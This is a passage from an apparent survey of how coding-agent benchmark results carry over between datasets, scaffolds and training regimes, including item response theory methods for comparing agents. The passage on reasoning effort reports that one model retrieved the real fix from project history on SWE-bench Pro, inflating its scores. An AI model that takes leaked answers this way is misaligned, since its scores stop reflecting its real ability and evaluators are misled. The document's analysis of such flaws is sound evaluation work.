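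The full *Hybrid-Gym* collection avoids the overlap between training and test tasks. Its 4,470 trajectories cover finding functions, locating the code behind an issue, tracing which functions a given function calls, and writing function bodies. None involves resolving an issue, writing tests for a bug or rebuilding a library. After training on them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B still scored 25.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. Its gains on the other two kinds of work were smaller, at 5.1 points for rebuilding libraries (Commit-0) and 7.9 for writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified). The share of SWE-bench runs in which the agent never repeated an action three times in a row rose from 70.6% to 98.2%, another sign that the original model had struggled to operate the scaffold.

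### Transfer between agentic benchmarks

Newer models start from higher scores, so learning to use a scaffold should explain less of their gains. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9B model on terminal tasks, partly by having it recover from its own failed attempts, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) did the reverse, training a 27B model on trajectories from software repositories and testing it on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) used no programming tasks for training, only 363 office tasks such as editing spreadsheets and managing calendars. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) studies a much narrower skill.

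| Training tasks | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 45.2% | 58.4% |
| Software repositories | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Office work | SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Translating C to Rust | SWE-bench Verified | 72.4% | 70.5% |

The model trained on terminal tasks gained 13.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, almost as much as the 14.6 it gained on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training on repository tasks raised terminal scores by only 3 points, but the gain appeared in both scaffolds tested. The two studies used different models and training methods, so they don't show that training on terminal tasks transfers better than training on repository tasks. The Rust model's loss of about ten tasks out of 500 could be chance.

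Training on SWE-bench Verified can also improve results on related datasets. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 230 of its issues for training and held out the other 270. They first trained a model to imitate recorded trajectories, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the held-out issues from 35.2% to 43.0%. On SWE-PolyBench, another collection of repository tasks, the score rose from 24.2% to 31.8%, and on SWE-bench Pro it went up by 4.5 points to 20.2%. The gains extended to these datasets with similar tasks, but the model solved nothing on the much harder DeepSWE before or after this stage.

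The widest test is *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, from the company Surge AI. Its researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, already a strong open model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if it broke any existing behaviour covered by tests.

| Benchmark | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
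|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, so those gains could individually be due to chance, but the results are convincing together. The pooled gain is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. This excludes Terminal-Bench 3, because version 4 reuses most of its tasks. The gain on SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours, would be the most impressive case of transfer, but it is only an increase from one to five solved tasks out of 20.

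Surge AI's researchers attribute the gains to better habits for finishing a job. On one DeepSWE task, the models had to add a feature that met 20 requirements. The original model built nearly all of it but defined two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed every test. The researchers read only pairs of runs in which the trained model succeeded and the original failed, so these examples can't show how often its habits changed. The training covered both repository and terminal tasks, so the study shows that training on a mix of tasks carries over to new benchmarks, but not whether training on one kind would be enough.

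### The meaning gap

Shibaev and colleagues use the term "meaning gap" for the difference between what a benchmark measures and what people conclude from it. Their example is the launch of Qwen3-Coder. Its developers reported results on eight coding-related benchmarks, five of them similar to SWE-bench, and summarised them as exceptional performance in coding and agentic tasks. Another company's blog post then cited Qwen3-Coder's 67% on SWE-bench, against 54.6% for GPT-4.1, as evidence that Chinese models were winning, although SWE-bench tests issue fixing rather than programming in general.

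The underlying problem is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. SWE-bench is supposed to measure general coding capability, which Shibaev and colleagues define as whatever makes a model's results on different programming tasks rise and fall together. But a SWE-bench score also depends on searching a repository, using tools and following a particular workflow, so one can't tell from a higher score alone which of these improved. For example, the training in the office-work experiment contained no programming, so the gain on SWE-bench Pro probably came from handling long tasks better.

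High rank correlations between benchmarks don't remove this problem. Developers train general models on many kinds of work at once, so a model that is better at one kind is usually better at others, even if training on one kind alone wouldn't improve the rest.

Rankings can also change between kinds of task. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 23.0% to 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified but loses to it by 43.5% to 60.2% on method completion. Both gaps are too large to be chance, though Shibaev and colleagues call this single reversal only suggestive. The gap between stronger models can also vary by task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are within 2 points of each other on method generation and completion, but GPT-5 leads by 79.7% to 61.0% on repair.

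Many papers on training report too few benchmarks to detect such differences. Shen and colleagues tested their *SERA* models only on SWE-bench Verified and say they don't know how well the models perform more broadly. In their own use, the model works well but tries to call a `submit` tool that exists in SWE-agent but not in Claude Code. They also found that Qwen2.5-32B scored 32.6% after training on SWE-smith data, while the newer Qwen3-32B scored only 25.3%. The two training sets differed in size, but the benefit of a dataset may depend on the model as well as on the benchmark.

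One reply to Shibaev and colleagues is that the field corrects its benchmarks over time. SWE-bench made up for the narrowness of HumanEval's short functions, and LiveCodeBench addressed contamination. Shibaev and colleagues are less optimistic, because people who read every gain as general progress have no reason to check whether gains carry over to other coding work. They also point out that SWE-bench remained the most popular benchmark of its kind even though researchers had raised concerns about its leaks and poor tests by 2024.

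OpenAI has since abandoned SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-bench Pro, both within a few months in 2026, which partly supports the reply. But a better set of issues still wouldn't measure test writing or code completion. Shibaev and colleagues want papers on training to use suites of varied tasks and report which abilities improved and which did not. They don't blame the developers of the SWE-agent checkpoints for missing the declines on Django, because the developers would have had to build new benchmarks to find them.

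## Do findings about scaffolds and tools hold on other datasets?

Changing a scaffold is much cheaper than training a model, and developers have tried many designs. *Inside the Scaffold* compared the source code of 13 open scaffolds. The scaffolds give the model between 0 and 37 tools, and between them they use seven strategies for keeping a long run within the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). When one scaffold beats another, it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered, or whether they would matter on other tasks. Experiments that change one component at a time on two datasets can help answer both questions.

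### Planning, tools and context management

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold with parts they could switch on and off. They ran four models in it on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. When planning is on, the model writes a task list, and the scaffold shows it the current list at every turn. The model has either bash (the command line) alone or the full set of eight tools for reading, searching and editing files, fetching web pages and running commands.

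The table shows how many percentage points each model's success rate gained from planning, and from the full tool set instead of bash alone. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference under the paired test that Liu and colleagues used on leaderboards, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Change | Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
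| Planning | Nemotron-3 30B | +11.6* | +4.5 | Same sign, smaller |
| Planning | Nemotron-3 120B | −2.6 | 0.0 | No clear effect on either |
| Planning | Nemotron-3 550B | −2.0 | −1.1 | No clear effect on either |
| Planning | Mistral Medium 3.5 | −0.4 | −2.2 | No clear effect on either |
| Full tool set | Nemotron-3 30B | +15.0* | +10.1* | Same sign, smaller |
| Full tool set | Nemotron-3 120B | +1.6 | +4.5 | No clear effect on either |
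| Full tool set | Nemotron-3 550B | −3.6* | −5.6 | Same sign |
| Full tool set | Mistral Medium 3.5 | +23.2* | −6.7 | Reversed |

The Terminal-Bench figures are much less certain, because that dataset has only 89 tasks and each setting had one run per task. If two settings have different outcomes on 20 of the 89 tasks, one setting has to solve at least 15 of those 20 for the difference to be significant, which is a gap of 11 percentage points. A missing asterisk in that column is therefore weak evidence that a change has no effect.

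Planning and tools both helped the weakest model on both datasets. Without planning, 69% of its runs on Verified ended before it had edited anything, compared with 28% with planning. The tools raised its success rate from 10.2% to 25.2% on Verified and from 3.4% to 13.5% on Terminal-Bench. The gain on Terminal-Bench is smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion (fourfold, compared with 2.5-fold on Verified).

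Mistral's result is the clearest reversal. Its loss on Terminal-Bench is six tasks and could be chance, but the effect of the tools differs by 30 points between the two datasets. The margin of error on that difference, calculated from the four success rates, is roughly 16 points, so the tools almost certainly help this model more on one dataset than on the other.

Fan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of work each benchmark requires. When Mistral had all the tools, it still used bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40% on Verified. Removing the other tools therefore changed little on Terminal-Bench. On Verified, a third of its bash-only runs ended without editing any file, compared with 1.2% of runs with the full set. The full set also comes with different instructions and automatic checks after each edit, so the effect comes from the whole interface,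 not just the number of tools.

Effects on cost can also reverse between datasets. Planning raised Nemotron-3 120B's average cost per task from $0.25 to $0.34 on Verified, but lowered it from $0.38 to $0.28 on Terminal-Bench. According to Fan and colleagues, planning cut short some very long runs on Terminal-Bench.

The third component, context management, shortens a run's history by deleting old tool output, having the model summarise earlier steps, or both. Without it, a run ends when its history no longer fits in the context window. The table shows the average gain in success rate across the four models and four management strategies at different window sizes.

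| Context window (tokens) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 64,000 | 15.9 points | 7.5 points |
| 96,000 | 5.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 128,000 | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |

The average gain from context management is positive on both datasets at every window size, but at 32,000 tokens it is almost four times as large on Verified, so someone who measured it only there would badly overestimate the benefit on Terminal-Bench. With the smallest window and no management, 79% of runs on Verified and 61% on Terminal-Bench ran out of space. With the largest window, the shares were 9% and 12%, and the gains were almost equal. A developer can count how many runs overflow on a new set of tasks before adding anything to the scaffold, so the effect of context management is easier to predict than that of planning or tools.

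Some strategies also stored the deleted output and gave the model a tool to retrieve it, but this made little difference on either dataset. Compared with deletion alone, it changed the success rate by an average of +0.4 points on Verified and −1.1 on Terminal-Bench. Most models almost never used the tool.

### When an effect depends on both the task and the agent

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced all of an agent's usual tools with one that runs Python or shell code and keeps variables between calls. They compared this with the agent's default tools and with a set-up limited to bash and tools for browsing files.

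The experiment tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 on two kinds of task. There were 100 tasks from SWE-bench that required modifying a repository, and 93 new tasks that required computing a result in areas such as data processing and numerical methods. Each agent attempted every task three times in each set-up. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the two alternatives.

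| Kind of task | Agent | Change in success rate | Change in cost | p-value for cost | Tasks where the single tool was cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing a result | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% | below 0.001 | 85 of 93 |
| Computing a result | Codex CLI | +2.5 points | −6.7% | 0.25 | 48 of 93 |
| Modifying a repository | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% | 0.12 | 44 of 100 |
| Modifying a repository | Codex CLI | +0.3 points | −19.9% | below 0.001 | 76 of 100 |

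None of the changes in success rate is statistically significant. The changes in cost are an example of an interaction, which means that the effect of one choice depends on something else, here the kind of task and the agent. To measure it, subtract the effect on one kind of task from the effect on the other:

Claude Code: 14.4 − (−24.6) = +39.0 points

Codex CLI: −19.9 − (−6.7) = −13.2 points

Moving from computation to repository work makes the single tool look much worse for Claude Code and somewhat better for Codex CLI. Both results would be close to zero if the kind of task made no difference. A developer can't correct for the change of dataset by adding a fixed amount, because the two agents need corrections in opposite directions. The average saving over the four combinations of agent and task type, about 9%, is also a poor guide, because it is off by more than 10 points in three of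 them.

A significant effect in one cell and a non-significant one in another don't establish an interaction, since the two effects could still be equal. The last column is better evidence of one. The single tool was cheaper for Claude Code on 91% of the computation tasks but only 44% of the repository tasks, while for Codex CLI the share rose from 52% to 76%. The cheaper alternative was the bash set-up on computation tasks and the default tools on repository tasks, so the different baselines may explain part of the change between the two kinds of task. They don't affect the contrast between the two agents on repository tasks.

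Yang and colleagues attribute that contrast to how each agent uses the tool. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, and it produced 40% more output on repository tasks. Most of its extra cost came from tasks it didn't reliably solve. On the 49 tasks it usually solved in all three set-ups, the single tool cost only 4% more, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex CLI combined several searches into one script and made 17 tool calls per run instead of 23. It also received fewer very long outputs, which would have added to the cost of processing.

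Codex CLI could still use its other tools, because the restriction was only an instruction in its prompt, but it rarely called its editing tool. The researchers also created the computation tasks themselves. Yang and colleagues expect the stable success rates to generalise better than the savings, which depend on how each company built its agent. But success rates weren't stable for every model, since Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified when it had only bash. Stronger models may simply cope better with an unfamiliar set of tools.

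### One simple scaffold on four benchmarks

Despite these interactions, one scaffold can work well on several datasets. Gupta and colleagues compared their single scaffold's results with 66 published scores for seven families of models on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 and DeepSWE. They matched or exceeded 61 of those scores. In 44 cases, the published score was within their 95% margin of error, and in the other 17, their own score was higher.

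They adjusted the scaffold mainly to the model family. For example, GPT models edit files through a patch format that suits them. Grok 4.2 did better with separate tools for viewing and editing, and without line numbers, which it had trouble distinguishing from the code.

Most of the published scores come from the models' developers, who have an incentive to choose a scaffold that suits their model and the benchmark. Matching those scores with one design is therefore good evidence that an agent doesn't need a different scaffold for each dataset. It is weaker evidence about any particular component, because Gupta and colleagues didn't remove the components one by one. They also changed some prompts and settings between datasets, and matching a score on Terminal-Bench 2 is fairly easy with a margin of 4 or 5 points. Their agent fell short of five published scores, four of them on SWE-bench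 Pro, where leaked fixes make scores harder to compare.

### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied this setting for eight models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They ran the Pro tasks in both the public version and a corrected one that removes the project history and blocks most internet access. The table shows the change in success rate from the "low" setting to the highest one tested, for six of the models.

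| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro, public | SWE-bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +21.3 | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.0 | +15.9 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.6 | +15.9 | 0.0 |
| Inkling | +5.6 | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | −4.5 | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +13.5 | +25.0 | +18.2 |

On the public version of Pro, more reasoning effort helped every model, often by a lot. All six gains are smaller on the corrected version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's disappears. This model read the real fix in the project history on 16% of the tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest effort. Much of the apparent benefit of reasoning therefore came from searching longer for the answer. A flaw in a dataset can distort the measured effect of a change as well as the scores.

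The direction of the effect is fairly consistent even without the leak, since five of the six models improved on each of the other two test sets. Individual figures are unreliable because each task was run only once per setting, and a single score on the 44 Pro tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points. Kimi K3's lower score on Terminal-Bench reflects four fewer solved tasks.

The extra cost of higher effort carries over between datasets more reliably. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the highest effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 times as much on the public version of Pro. Sun and colleagues therefore tried starting at the lowest setting and rerunning at the highest only if a check failed. This succeeded at least as often as always using the highest setting, as expected, since it allows a second attempt when the first fails. It saved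 money for seven of the eight models on the corrected version of Pro but for only four on Terminal-Bench.

On *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws, raising GLM-5.1's effort from low to high increased its success rate by a similar number of percentage points whether or not it received feedback on its attempts. The rate rose from 25.0% to 38.3% with feedback and from 6.7% to 18.3% without it.

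### Instruction files and sub-agents

Developers often add a file such as `AGENTS.md` to a repository to tell agents about its layout, commands and conventions. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested such files with four agents on two datasets, SWE-bench Lite and CTXBENCH. The projects in SWE-bench Lite had no such files, so the agents wrote them. CTXBENCH is a new set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had already written their own.

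| Effect of a file written by an agent | SWE-bench Lite | CTXBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | −0.5 points (p = 0.87) | −2 points (p = 0.37) |
| Average number of steps | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Cost | +20% | +23% |

The main findings hold on both datasets. The files raised costs by about a fifth and did not measurably improve success. The developers' own files, available only on CTXBENCH, raised the success rate by 2.4 points, but this could be chance. Some of the finer results differ in direction between the datasets. Files written by stronger models helped two weaker agents by 2% on Lite and hurt them by 3% on CTXBENCH. Differences this small may well be noise, but someone who had tested only one dataset could easily have based advice on its result.

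Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on success, using 17 tasks from three repositories with Claude Code and Codex CLI. Khatri suggests that experiments on such files may disagree because a change can only show a benefit on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these tasks differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were of this kind for only one agent. A set of tasks that can reveal an effect for Codex CLI may therefore be too easy or too hard to reveal one for Claude Code.

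In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the same score on two tasks at all five levels of reasoning effort, because it already had full marks at the default level. The paper rightly does not conclude that effort is irrelevant.

There is less evidence about designs that divide the work among several agents. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) assigns finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the result to separate sub-agents, and makes them reason explicitly about how the code will run. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the version with sub-agents but without this reasoning resolved 53%, the same as mini-SWE-agent. With the reasoning, it resolved 68%. The sub-agents alone therefore seem to have added nothing, but the experiment used only one dataset. The result could differ on longer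 tasks, where a single agent is more likely to run out of context.

### What a comparison on one dataset supports

Many scaffold comparisons use a single dataset. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), for example, uses 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. If the difference between two scaffolds is larger than chance, a developer can conclude that one did better with the models tested, on that kind of task and under the same limits. That is a good reason to try the better scaffold, but not to expect a gain of the same size on other datasets. For some choices, such as the tool set, the option that did better on one dataset may even do worse on another.

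Higher reasoning effort and instruction files raised costs on both datasets where researchers measured them, so a developer can reasonably expect higher costs on other datasets too. A gain in success rate is more likely to carry over if its cause is known and also present in the new tasks, such as runs that overflow the context window. It is less likely to carry over to a much stronger model, since planning and extra tools mainly helped a weak one. A finding of "no effect" needs a check that the agent didn't solve nearly all the tasks or fail nearly all of them.

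The most direct check is to run both scaffolds with the intended model on one's own tasks. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about 120 to 200 tasks, and that repeating a small set of tasks is a poor substitute for using more tasks. A smaller trial can still reveal a serious mismatch between model and scaffold. At the rates Fan and colleagues found for Mistral on SWE-bench Verified, 20 runs with bash alone would include six or seven that end without any edit, while 20 runs with the full tool set would usually include none.

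## Can agents tested on different tasks be compared?

Two agents that a developer wants to compare have often run on different datasets. Suppose agent A resolved 70% of the tasks in one dataset and agent B resolved 50% of those in another. These scores don't establish that A is better, because its tasks may have been easier. Running both agents on the same tasks would settle which is better, but Ge and colleagues put the cost of an average run on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500.

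Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes it clear why that doesn't follow. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent of ability 1.5 solves a task of difficulty 0.5 with probability 0.73 and a task of difficulty 2.5 with probability 0.27. The same agent would therefore score about 73% on a dataset of the easier tasks and 27% on a dataset of the harder ones.

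If all tasks within a dataset are equally difficult, A's score of 70% means its ability is 0.85 above the difficulty of its tasks, and B's score of 50% means its ability equals the difficulty of its tasks. B is the better agent if its tasks are more than 0.85 harder than A's, and otherwise A is at least as good. The two scores don't show how much harder or easier B's tasks are than A's.

Real datasets mix easy and hard tasks, and the mix affects the gap between two agents' scores even when both attempt the same tasks. An agent of ability 1.5 scores 50% on a dataset where half the tasks have difficulty 0.5 and half have 2.5, and also on one where every task has difficulty 1.5. An agent of ability 2.5 scores 69% on the mixed dataset and 73% on the uniform one, so the gap is 19 points on the first and 23 on the second.

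Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, proved a limit on how much the gap between two models' scores can change when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes. They put difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far apart two mixes are by how far the average task would have to move along that scale to turn one mix into the other. If the gap changes by at most 5 percentage points for each 0.1 of difficulty, and the mixes are 0.1 apart, the overall gap can change by at most 5 points, so a 10-point lead could not become a loss. The limit assumes that the datasets differ only in difficulty, and not, for example, in the kind of work.

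### Linking two datasets through shared agents

The ability scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances unchanged. So if two datasets have no agents in common, shifting one dataset's scale relative to the other's doesn't change how well the model fits the results. An agent that has run on both datasets fixes the relative position of the two scales.

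Suppose agent C resolved 80% of A's dataset and 40% of B's. C's ability is 1.39 above the difficulty of A's tasks and 0.41 below that of B's, so B's tasks are 1.79 harder and B is the better agent by 0.94. The model predicts that B would resolve 86% of A's dataset and that A would resolve 28% of B's. If C had resolved 75% of B's dataset instead, B's tasks would be only 0.29 harder, and A would be the better agent.

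The comparison depends entirely on C, which might be unusually good at one kind of task. More shared agents make the link more reliable, but checking it properly takes many. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the results of seven AI systems on two versions of a measure of how long a task AI can complete, produced by the organisation METR. If the new version had shifted every system's result by the same amount, a line through the results would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a simple shift doesn't fit well.

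Six or seven shared systems are enough to reliably detect such a departure only if it is near 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 to 31 systems, if the noise and the spread of scores stay the same.

When every agent attempts every task, the model doesn't change the ranking. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, fitted a Rasch model to 250 tasks that every agent had attempted four times, and the estimated abilities were in the same order as the plain scores. The model did, however, put agents and tasks on a common scale. On that scale, 66 tasks had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so even this agent would probably fail them more often than not.

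### Linking through models and scaffolds

Coding leaderboards share few complete agents, because a company often submits its own scaffold to only one of them. Individual models and scaffolds recur more often. Ge and colleagues therefore split an agent's ability into two parts:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty))

An invented example shows how this can join two datasets that have no agent in common. Each dataset's tasks are again equally difficult.

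| Agent | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 in scaffold X | 73% | not run |
| Model 2 in scaffold X | 50% | not run |
| Model 2 in scaffold Y | 62% | not run |
| Model 1 in scaffold Y | not run (prediction: 82%) | 50% |

Based on the results in scaffold X, model 1's ability is 1.0 higher than model 2's. Based on model 2's results, using scaffold Y instead of X raises ability by 0.5. Model 1 in scaffold Y should therefore have an ability 1.5 above the difficulty of the first dataset, which corresponds to resolving 82% of its tasks. It resolved 50% of the second dataset, so those tasks must be 1.5 harder than the first dataset's.

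A shared model would not be enough to compare agents tested on different datasets. If scaffold Y had run only on the second dataset, a low score there could mean that the tasks are hard or that Y is a poor scaffold, and there would be no way to tell which from the results.

Ge and colleagues fitted this model to SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, GSO and Terminal-Bench 2.0 together, leaving out tasks that no agent had solved. The average difficulty was −0.87 for Verified, 0.41 for Pro and 2.91 for GSO. GPT-5's estimated ability was 2.01 and mini-SWE-agent's was −0.46, so the agent that combines them has an ability of 1.55. Its predicted chance of solving a task of average difficulty is 92% on Verified, 76% on Pro and 20% on GSO. These are not predictions of its resolve rates, because each dataset also contains much easier and much harder tasks.

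Many of the links rest on little data. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once, so a single agent's results determine each one's estimated ability, which tends to be high if the agent used a strong model. Claude Code's estimate is low, at −0.71, but its results came only from Terminal-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude Code repairs code in repositories.

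### Predicting the difficulty of tasks that no agent has attempted

A new benchmark has no results to link. Ge and colleagues estimate the difficulty of its tasks from their content, in four steps:

1. Fit abilities and difficulties to the results on existing benchmarks, then hold the difficulties fixed.
2. Describe each task by 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the issue, the tests and the gold patch and rates, for instance, how far the issue hints at the solution and how complex the code change is. GPT-5.4 explores the repository and rates properties such as its size. Ten ratings concern the issue, three the repository, one the tests and one the gold patch.
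3. Find the weights that make a weighted sum of the ratings match the fitted difficulties as closely as possible. The method, ridge regression, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, so that a few odd tasks don't dominate.
4. Rate a new task, calculate its weighted sum, and enter the result as the difficulty in the formula for success.

They judge the predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. If two successful runs had predictions of 0.8 and 0.4, and two failed runs had 0.6 and 0.3, the successful run would have the higher prediction in three of the four pairs of a successful and a failed run, so the AUC would be 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and the AUC is 1 when every successful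 run has a higher prediction than every failed run.

The table compares three tests. The baseline uses only average success rates. The upper bound comes from a model that had access to all the results, including those it was meant to predict.

| What the model had not seen | Dataset | Baseline | Prediction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
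| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |
| Some of the tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Some of the tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Some pairings of known models and scaffolds | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Some pairings of known models and scaffolds | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

For an unseen benchmark, the predictions cover less than 40% of the distance from the baseline to the upper bound. For unseen pairings, they cover 80% on Verified and 88% on Terminal-Bench. The pairings are easier to predict because other agents have already attempted the same tasks, so the tasks' difficulty is known. For an unseen benchmark, difficulty has to be judged from the tasks' content, which is less reliable.

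The AUC for an unseen benchmark also doesn't show whether the predicted difficulties are too high or too low overall, which matters for comparing agents across datasets. If every predicted difficulty on SWE-bench Pro were too low by 2, all the predicted chances of success would be too high, but their order and the AUC would be the same. The 0.696 therefore measures how well the method sorts runs within Pro and is no evidence that the method can estimate how much harder Pro is than Verified.

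The predictions also use material that most users of a benchmark don't have before its release. In a test on unseen GSO tasks, adding the gold patch to the other information raised the AUC from 0.728 to 0.774. But on Terminal-Bench, the task description alone gave an AUC of 0.789, and adding all the other information raised it by only 0.01.

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) got a similarly modest result in *Messier* with a larger collection of 30 benchmarks, 11,891 tasks and 745 agents, which included Ge and colleagues' data. They predicted difficulty from numerical summaries of each task's text and reference answer, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the fitted difficulties. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark did almost as well, at 0.47, but that average is unknown for a new benchmark. Within benchmarks, the correlation for their predictions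 was 0.30.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

For most benchmarks, only total scores are public, not the result on each task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked benchmarks using these totals. Their formula treats a whole benchmark much as the Rasch model treats a task, but adds a slope:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

They fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Each model needed scores on at least four benchmarks to provide enough overlap to connect them. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

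Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. The 2026 method, described in *Methodology*, reports a 90% interval of plausible values for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end give little information about its capability. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

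The slope matters when converting scores. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Models at 140 and 150 on the index should score 39% and 59% on WeirdML, and 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI. A 20-point lead on WeirdML therefore reflects the same difference in capability as a 47-point lead on ARC-AGI.

Krsteski and colleagues checked the index against their own data by fitting a Rasch model to results on individual tasks. Their ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's general index, and 0.85 with its software engineering index across 56 models. The two methods agree well, but both use public benchmark results, and models that differ widely in ability would produce a high correlation anyway.

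### One number for ability

Under the Rasch model, the agent with higher ability is more likely to solve any given task, so it should score higher on every dataset, apart from random variation. The model can't represent a change in order like the one between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. Giving each benchmark its own slope doesn't help, because a steeper slope widens a lead but can't reverse it. The abilities the model estimates for such a pair are a compromise and may not describe performance on either dataset well.

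Using a single number is still defensible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores. A single scale should therefore rank most models roughly correctly, but the remaining variation can determine which of two close models ranks higher.

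Some of that variation is systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the same overperformance in most generations of Claude models.

The software engineering index reduces this problem. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this index keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its coding scores alone. It is the better choice for comparing coding models, but it still averages across coding benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether two models change order from one benchmark to another.

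### Adding model and scaffold abilities

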